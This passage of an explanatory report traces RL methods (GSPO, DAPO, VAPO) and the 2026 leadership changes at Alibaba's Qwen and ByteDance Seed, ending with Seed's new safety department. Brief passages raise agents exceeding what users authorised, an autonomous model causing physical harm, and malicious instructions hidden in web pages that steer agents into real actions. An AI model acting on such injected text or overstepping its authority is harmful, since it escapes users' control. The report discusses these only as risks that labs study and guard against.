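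RL on language models usually reuses each batch of answers for several updates, so by the later updates the model has changed since it wrote them. GRPO corrects for this token by token, dividing each token's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that wrote it. This correction works when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample at each position in an answer. The team argued that the correction was therefore mostly noise, which built up over long answers.

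They also saw a mismatch between the reward and the correction. A checker gives one score to a whole answer, so they thought the correction should apply to the whole answer too. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps GRPO's advantage but replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for each answer *i*:

s_i = (P_new(answer i) / P_old(answer i))^(1/L_i)

P_new is the answer's probability under the current model, P_old is its probability under the model that wrote it, and L_i is its length in tokens. The exponent makes the ratios for long and short answers comparable. If every token became 0.1% more likely, a 1,000-token answer would become about 2.7 times as likely and a 10,000-token answer about 22,000 times as likely. With the exponent, the ratio is 1.001 for both.

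GSPO differs from GRPO when, for example, one token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has become three times as likely and the rest have not changed. GRPO gives that token three times the weight of the others when lowering their probabilities, because its limit on updates does not apply to tokens in a wrong answer that have become more likely. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole answer, here 3^(1/1000) or about 1.0011, so every token gets the same weight.

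The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed after a single update, so a token's probability could jump for reasons unrelated to what the model had learned. With GRPO, the team had needed a workaround called Routing Replay, which recorded the old choice of experts and reused it when calculating the ratios. GSPO trained stably without it and scored higher with the same amount of computing, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO for exceeding its limits. This supports the view that much of GRPO's token-level signal was noise.

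In December 2025 several of the GSPO researchers returned to the question in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, which gave a mathematical justification for token-level training when the model has changed little since generating its answers. They found Routing Replay essential after all when they reused answers for many updates.

Chujie Zheng is first author of both papers. Yu co-authored both, and Zhou Jingren and Lin are listed last, where senior researchers usually appear. The author lists are not alphabetical, so they are better evidence of who did the work than the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which orders its contributors by given name. On this evidence, Zheng led the work on the algorithm and Yu ran the wider post-training effort.

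### Lin's views in January 2026

Lin gave his fullest recent account of where the field was going at the AGI-Next summit. The two English versions of the panel differ. ChinaTalk cut the transcript by about half. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* is presented as a full transcript but is loosely translated. In one passage, Lin recalls a conversation with people from Thinking Machines Lab in the Geopolitechs version, but from DeepMind in ChinaTalk's. Only the Geopolitechs version includes his remarks on RL and safety, so their substance is more reliable than their wording.

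Lin thought RL was still at an early stage because labs had applied far less computing power to it than they could. He expected the next advance to come from models that learn for themselves and act on their own initiative. He suggested that a model's surroundings might in future prompt it, as a person has to do today, and that the model would decide what to do.

He said this kind of initiative would create a bigger risk than harmful content because a model could do something dangerous, and gave the example of one throwing a bomb into the conference venue. The translation calls this concern "behavioral safety". He compared making such models safe to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. He still considered this initiative a critical next step.

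The safety tests DeepSeek and Moonshot had published for R1 and Kimi K2 did not cover this second kind of risk. The comparison with a child is less helpful because it gives developers a goal, but no way to check whether a model has adopted the values they meant to teach, and no point at which they should hold back its abilities until it has.

In both versions, Lin put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20%, and called that optimistic. (Recode China AI later reported this as "less than a 20% chance of winning the AI race".) His main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much, and said American labs used much of it for research on next-generation models, while Qwen used most of its own to deliver what it had already promised.

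### The departures of March 2026

Hui left in January 2026 and joined Meta. The same month, Alibaba hired Zhou Hao, a researcher from Google DeepMind. According to his LinkedIn profile, he had led work on multi-step RL for Gemini 3.0.

On 2 March the Qwen team released a set of small Qwen3.5 models, which Elon Musk publicly praised. TechNode, citing unnamed sources, reported that Lin submitted his resignation the next afternoon. Just after midnight on 4 March he posted on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Yu left too, on 3 March by most accounts, though Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) dates his exit to the 4th.

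Tongyi Lab called an emergency meeting for 1 p.m. that day. According to 36Kr's account, translated by Geopolitechs, senior Qwen researcher Dayiheng Liu put the team's questions about the planned reorganisation, Zhou Hao's role and the allocation of resources to Alibaba's leaders. Chief executive Eddie Wu and the other executives said they were expanding Qwen, not shrinking it. Jiang Fang, the head of personnel, admitted that they had explained the changes badly. According to Recode China AI, she also ruled out making exceptions to bring Lin back.

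Wu then confirmed Lin's departure in an internal email and promised to keep releasing open models and to spend more on AI research, according to the technology outlet APPSO. Lin said goodbye to colleagues on 7 March.

### Why Lin left

Neither Lin nor Alibaba has fully explained his departure. Lin's post and Wu's email confirm that he left, but little else. One colleague wrote publicly that leaving had not been Lin's choice, which could mean that Alibaba pushed him out or only that it left him with no role he wanted.

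The reorganisation has the best evidence behind it. LatePost, a Chinese business outlet, reported that Tongyi Lab planned to break up Qwen and merge its pre-training, post-training and infrastructure teams with other groups in the lab. The plan would have left Lin managing less, and he had spent the previous year arguing for closer ties between Qwen's teams. LatePost cited unnamed sources, but the executives' answers at the meeting show that some reorganisation was under way and that staff objected to it.

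Zhou Hao's arrival was part of the same dispute. LatePost reported that he would take over Yu's job and report directly to Zhou Jingren rather than to Lin. Some speculated that he would be placed above Lin, but 36Kr found that Alibaba had not yet decided his role. Willison thought a new superior had probably triggered Lin's resignation, but said he had not confirmed this.

Staff complained about a shortage of computing power, asking why outside customers could buy capacity from Alibaba Cloud when Qwen's own researchers didn't have enough. Zhou Jingren conceded that resources were tight, which fits what Lin had said in January. But the shortage was not new, and it doesn't explain why Lin left that week. Recode China AI suggests that the shortage and his departure were connected, because a smaller team would have had a claim on fewer chips.

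The role of commercial pressure in Lin's departure is harder to judge. LatePost reported that some executives considered Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product", and that Alibaba wanted its models to do more for its cloud business and its consumer app, which trailed ByteDance's Doubao. A related theory is that Alibaba was losing faith in open source. According to a Phoenix summary of Bloomberg's reporting, there were doubts inside the company about the policy around the time Lin left. If so, they did not last, since Alibaba later allowed developers to customise Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model.

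These explanations are compatible. TechNode, Geopolitechs and Recode China AI all drew on LatePost's reporting, so their agreement on the reorganisation adds little independent evidence.

### Dayiheng Liu and Zhou Hao

For the next six months Qwen had no permanent head. Zhou Jingren filled in, while Liu ran pre-training and temporarily took charge of post-training and coding, according to DoNews, citing LatePost. Liu was therefore running functions that Tongyi Lab had reportedly planned to separate. 36Kr had called Liu the RL lead in March, so his title before then is uncertain.

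Alibaba reorganised again in June, moving its model teams into a new unit called Token Foundry, directly under Wu. It also made Zhou Jingren the group's chief scientist, responsible for setting up a new research institute. A DoNews column, *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), interprets the appointment as a promotion that took him away from running the models. Alibaba described the appointment as recognition of his work.

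In September, The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* named Liu as head of Qwen's language models, citing two unnamed employees. Liu then appeared under that title at Alibaba's Apsara cloud conference on 22 September. He received his doctorate from Sichuan University in 2020 and joined Alibaba in 2021 after a short time at Huawei. He had worked on Qwen since its first generation.

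Zhou Hao runs post-training. In late November an online publisher claimed that he had left. Alibaba denied it and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). The Qwen team pointed out that the article also got a character in his name wrong. The denial is the strongest public evidence that he still holds the job.

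Liu's Apsara speech was mostly about capabilities. He described Qwen3.8-Max improving itself for more than a month with almost no human involvement, building training pipelines, making its own data, designing experiments and looking for faults. After 33 rounds, its score on an Artificial Analysis index had risen from 40 to 45. Liu said such self-improvement was only beginning to enter Qwen's work. Lin had partly anticipated this at AGI-Next, where he said that automating AI research might not need much self-learning, because training models could become a standard process.

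Liu also called larger models one of the main routes to superintelligence. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) reported that Qwen4 was already in training and that he planned for later versions to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. He promised to keep Qwen open, saying AI's value should not belong to only a few companies.

He gave his clearest warning at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November, where he told young people not to rely on AI so heavily that it did their thinking for them and they lost their own judgement, according to Guangming Online's *刘大一恒谈AI开源* (2026). Lin's concern was about the models rather than their users, and it applies more strongly to a model that can design its own training.

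### Pragmatik Labs

Lin announced his own company, Pragmatik Labs, on 11 August 2026. The Shanghai-based company develops agents for software and the physical world. The investment firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG led its first funding round, and Tencent also took part. Dina noticed that Lin's announcement also listed as an investor a 10-billion-yuan fund financed entirely by the Shanghai government. Lin did not disclose a valuation, but 字母榜 puts it at about $2 billion.

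The name comes partly from pragmatics, the study of meaning in context, which first drew Lin to linguistics. It also reflects his view that AGI should prove itself by solving real problems. On its website, the company invites applications from people who want to build superintelligence.

Pragmatik takes up the ideas Lin described in January, when he said that agents confined to a computer were too limited and that the most interesting work of the next three to five years would involve robots. Agents that work through robots could also do physical harm, as in his example of the bomb. On the company's website, Dina lists digital agents, physical agents, frontier research and products as areas of work, but not safety.

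## ByteDance Seed: Wu Yonghui, Zhu Wenjia and the 2026 reorganisation

About a month after R1 appeared, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, to run foundational research at Seed. His job resembled a chief scientist's, and he reported to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to TechNode's *former google deepmind vp joins bytedance as seed team research lead* (2025). According to the same article, Zhu Wenjia still led Seed, but several algorithm and technology leaders who had reported to Zhu now reported to Wu.

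Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* cited insiders who said Wu would replace Zhu as head of Seed. When asked, ByteDance didn't confirm this, but said Wu would concentrate on basic research and Zhu on applying the models, and that both would report to Liang. By that description, they could have been equals. By October 2026, though, press accounts of an internal email called Wu the head of Seed.

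Zhu's role, or at least its description, changed again. When he gave a public talk in December 2026, STAR Market Daily's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026) introduced him as responsible for post-training. The Chinese phrase is looser than a job title, so others may share the responsibility. It is also compatible with the 2025 statement, since post-training turns a model into something people can use.

### DAPO

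Seed's best-known work on RL, *DAPO*, by Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, came out on 17 March 2025. Researchers from Seed and Tsinghua University had been trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results with GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model. DeepSeek had trained the same model with R1-Zero's method to a score of 47% on the 2024 AIME, but the researchers reached only 30% with plain GRPO. They suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its report, and *DAPO* describes the changes that closed the gap.

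They noticed that the model's answers to a question soon became nearly identical. The model had stopped exploring, so RL had few new approaches to reward. They traced this to GRPO's limit on the size of updates.

The limit applies to r, the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability when the model wrote the answer. In a good answer, training stops raising a token's probability once r exceeds 1 + ε_high. In a bad answer, it stops lowering the probability once r falls below 1 − ε_low. Most labs set both values to 0.2.

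That upper limit restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 90% would reach the limit only at 108%, which is impossible, so the limit has no effect on it. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, even though it may be the one that starts a new line of reasoning.

DAPO separates the two limits, raising ε_high to 0.28 and leaving ε_low at 0.2. The 1% token can now reach 1.28%. The increase compounds, so if the token rose exactly to the limit with every new batch of answers, it would pass 50% after 16 batches instead of 22. The team left the lower limit alone because loosening it would have let training push unlikely tokens to zero, which would again have narrowed what the model tried. DeepSeek's revised report later credited three people with loosening GRPO's limit for R1, so its team had probably run into a similar problem.

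The other half of the name, "dynamic sampling", deals with questions on which every answer gets the same score. These questions provide no training signal in GRPO, and they become more common as the model improves. This experiment used sixteen answers per question, so a question the model gets right 95% of the time has a 44% chance of producing sixteen correct answers. Each batch was meant to contain 512 questions. If all the answers got the same score on 40% of them, only about 307 would contribute to training.

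DAPO discards such questions and keeps sampling until it has 512 with mixed results. In this example, that would take about 853 questions. The team found that the extra sampling did not make training take longer overall, because the model needed fewer steps.

DAPO makes two further changes related to answer length. One gives every token the same weight. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. GRPO therefore penalises long stretches of repetition or gibberish only lightly.

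The team had also been penalising any answer that ran into the length limit, even when its reasoning was sound. They first tried leaving such answers out of training, then introduced a gradual penalty, which rises from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 0.5 at 18,432 and 1 at the limit of 20,480. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer that only just fits scores close to 0.

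The team added the changes one at a time:

| Change added | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30% |
| Leave out answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper limit on updates | 38% |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| Replace questions with uniform scores | 50% |

Dynamic sampling seems to matter most, but the size of each gain may depend on the order, since the team tested each change only on top of the earlier ones. The 20-point improvement on their own baseline is much better evidence than the 3-point lead over DeepSeek. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3 points is less than one problem. Seed's researchers wrote a month later that two RL runs can differ by as much as 10 points. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, although a step that includes extra sampling takes more compute.

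DAPO may have been most useful for the code and data that the team released with it. The code runs on verl, Seed's open-source RL framework, and the data consists of about 17,000 mathematics problems rewritten to have whole-number answers that a simple rule could check. Other researchers could therefore repeat the experiment, whereas DeepSeek's first report had not made its results easy to reproduce.

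The paper's unusually clear credits list Qiying Yu, who had posts at both Seed and Tsinghua, as project lead and group everyone else under algorithm, infrastructure, dataset or supervision. Wu is one of eight supervisors. The paper appeared only three weeks after news of his hiring, so his listing probably reflects his position more than close involvement.

### Seed1.5-Thinking

In April 2025 Seed used these methods in a full reasoning model. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports a score of 86.7% on the 2024 AIME, about seven points above R1's, though the model has 200 billion parameters, less than a third of R1's. The model did slightly worse than R1 at fixing real software bugs and much worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (12.9% to R1's 30.1%). The team attributed the SimpleQA result to the model's size, since recall depends more on how much a model can store than on how well it reasons.

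Seed's second method, VAPO, kept PPO's value network, which DeepSeek and Moonshot had both left out. Seed's researchers trained the network on the fine-tuned model's answers before RL began, so that its first predictions would not misdirect the model's training. VAPO beat DAPO by 60% to 50% on the Qwen model, and by 79% to 73% in a shorter test on a Seed model with 150 billion parameters. These results suggest that, despite Moonshot's objection, the network can help if a lab trains it carefully.

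Seed also found, as Moonshot had, that a network checking answers does far better if it reasons first. On 456 cases chosen because they confused the simpler checker, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 99.3%. The team also thought the reasoning checker was harder to fool.

Unlike *DAPO*, the report names no lead. It lists 16 core contributors by surname, and all but Wenyuan Xu had also worked on DAPO. That overlap is good evidence that the DAPO group was the centre of Seed's reasoning work in early 2025. Wu and Zhu appear only in the much longer second list, as Liang Wenfeng does in DeepSeek's report on R1.

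Lin Yan, one of the core contributors, also supervised DAPO and is the last-named author of VAPO. The person who now runs Seed's safety department is called Yan Lin, which is the same name written surname first, as is usual in Chinese. They may well be the same person, but the shared name does not prove it.

### Hiring, departures and the August reorganisation

Seed has lost and hired many researchers since then. According to reports summarised on DoNews' *字节Seed* page, seven key researchers had left in 2025 by mid-November, some for Meta and Apple. By April 2026, more than 70 people had reportedly left in about a year, 30 of them for Tencent.

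ByteDance has also recruited from its rivals. In 2026 it hired DeepSeek's Daya Guo, who shares the main credit for R1-Zero. It also reportedly hired Yu Bowen, who had run post-training at Qwen. ByteDance denied a press report of Guo's pay, so the reported figure is not reliable evidence of what such researchers earn.

In August Seed reorganised its foundation-model team. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new top-level departments:

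| Department | Reported work |
|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Data for pre-training |
| Horizon RL | RL to raise the model's basic intelligence |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Business uses and agents, for products including Doubao and Dola |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Conversation models for consumers |

Horizon RL brought together researchers from the post-training, reasoning and visual-understanding teams, according to a machine-translated report carried by the investment platform Webull. The report lists the department's head as Tang Shengyu, but that spelling is doubtful because the same translation turns another Chinese manager's name into a Korean-looking one. The name "Horizon" is older than the department. ByteDance Seed's LLM team uses it on its research page for a project on the limits of long-reasoning models that aims to solve problems people cannot yet solve.

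The new structure separates improving a model's reasoning from making its answers more useful to people, two jobs that DeepSeek combined in R1's final stage. At least three departments now share post-training. Zhu is described as responsible for post-training, but this could mean overseeing all of those departments or only some, so it is risky to call any one person the lead of Seed's post-training.

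Two well-known researchers, Huang Wenhao and Zhou Chang, left in 2026. The Information reported that Zhou, who had come from Alibaba, oversaw work on world models, which simulate physical surroundings. In June he reportedly also took charge of Seed's robotics team.

Zhou had left by 19 November. A column published by 钛媒体, *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, attributes his departure to a dispute over direction, in which ByteDance's own people beat an outsider. The column's insider is Zeng Yan, who joined from university in 2021 and led pre-training for the video model Seedance. The column is weak evidence of why Zhou left, because it is commentary and a fight between two camps makes a neat story.

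### The refusal to distil

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, reportedly told Seed in July 2026 that it would not rely on distillation to improve its models (TechNode, *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation*, 2026). He ruled out training on the outputs of other companies' models. His reported remarks do not seem to have been aimed at labs distilling their own models, as Qwen and Zhipu do.

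Zhu explained the policy publicly on 3 December, at ByteDance's scholarship awards. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, call it the first time a Seed manager had systematically explained Seed's technical thinking to outsiders. Zhu said Seed had discussed distillation and recognised that it was the easiest way to release a strong model within months. But he said AGI was still at an early stage, and a lab that took shortcuts now would struggle to approach the upper limit of intelligence.

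He gave two practical reasons. He expected distillation to become less valuable as models did more of their thinking internally, in a form people cannot read, because the reasoning a rival could collect would be stranger and less useful. He also argued that distilled data hides how good a lab's own work is. Adding a few trillion tokens of it in post-training improves the model quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its pre-training was any good. The team also doesn't learn how to make such data, because another company made it.

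The second argument is the better one today, since the first depends on a forecast. But the second supports caution more than a ban. A lab that has the resources for an extra run could train one version with the distilled data and one without, then compare them. Both of Zhu's reasons concern building a stronger model. In the published summary of his talk, he does not discuss whether a lab has a right to use its rivals' outputs.

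The main criticism of the policy, made in DoNews's summary of the August reports, is that it caused ByteDance's models to fall behind those of its peers. Zhu conceded that ByteDance was still clearly behind labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he was not certain it could reach the front. He said the company might suffer badly if it fell behind while insisting on its own research. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the policy, because Seed also has less data and computing power than those labs. Zhu cited an industry guess that they pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use, and that at least half of those tokens are synthetic.

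ByteDance is trying to close the gap by spending more and building larger models. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report from May that it was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, the latter about four times the 2025 figure. Zhu said Seed's next model would be significantly larger, and that ByteDance had not invested in other general-purpose model companies because it wanted to concentrate its resources. In August, the press reported early discussions of a model with more than 5 trillion parameters.

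Zhu wanted AGI for familiar reasons: to cure diseases, find new materials and discover laws of physics. None of the 25 points in 邓 and 张's summary is about safety, although Seed had announced a safety department only seven weeks earlier. They chose which points to include, so Zhu may have talked about safety too.

### The Model-Alignment and Preparedness department

On 13 October 2026 the Shanghai news outlet The Paper reported an internal email setting up a department called "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness". Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu (杨, 2026, *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*). The department took in Seed's existing Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team. The Paper called Seed the first leading Chinese AI lab with a separate department for safety and alignment. Most others had left that work to company-wide compliance systems.

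Seed publicly confirmed the department the next day and advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that Seed promised them computing power comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models. If Seed keeps that promise, the computing power will matter more than the number of hires, because safety researchers who cannot train or test large models can do little about how they behave.

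The announcement, as reported in 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026), divides the work into three parts:

- **Basic systems.** The department will write rules for how models should behave, build safety evaluations and make models better at recognising and resisting risks.
- **Safety training.** It will look for better methods at every stage from pre-training to RL, and have models attack and defend against one another automatically.
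- **Unknown risks.** It will develop training that carries over to new situations, improve the models' own judgement, and build ways to detect dangerous behaviour, stop it and trace its cause.

The remit also covers the risks of models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of agents going beyond what people intend or have authorised. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) adds that Seed plans more public cooperation with outside researchers and independent evaluators. The remit is much broader than the published tests of R1 and Kimi K2, and it includes the behavioural risk that worried Junyang Lin.

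Seed has commercial reasons to care about that risk. Seed2.1, released in June 2026, can handle files, call tools and set up software environments, and ByteDance offers it through Doubao, which had 382 million active users that month. 郑 points out in *字节Seed单设安全部门* that a misunderstood request or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can now lead to a real action. In May, Chinese regulators issued guidance that agents must not exceed their authority and that users should have the final say over agents' decisions. Seed describes safety as a core capability that will decide whether it can deploy models at scale.

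It is less clear what the department can do when it finds a problem. 郑 wrote in October that ByteDance had not disclosed whether the department would take part in decisions to release a model, or whether it could demand more tests or suspend a feature. Yan reports to Wu, which gives Yan direct access to the person in charge of the models, but also means that a warning from Yan goes first to the executive whose release it would delay. 郑 suggests that Seed publish which models it evaluates, how outside tests fit into a release and what happens after a bad result. For comparison, 郑 cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches set levels of capability.
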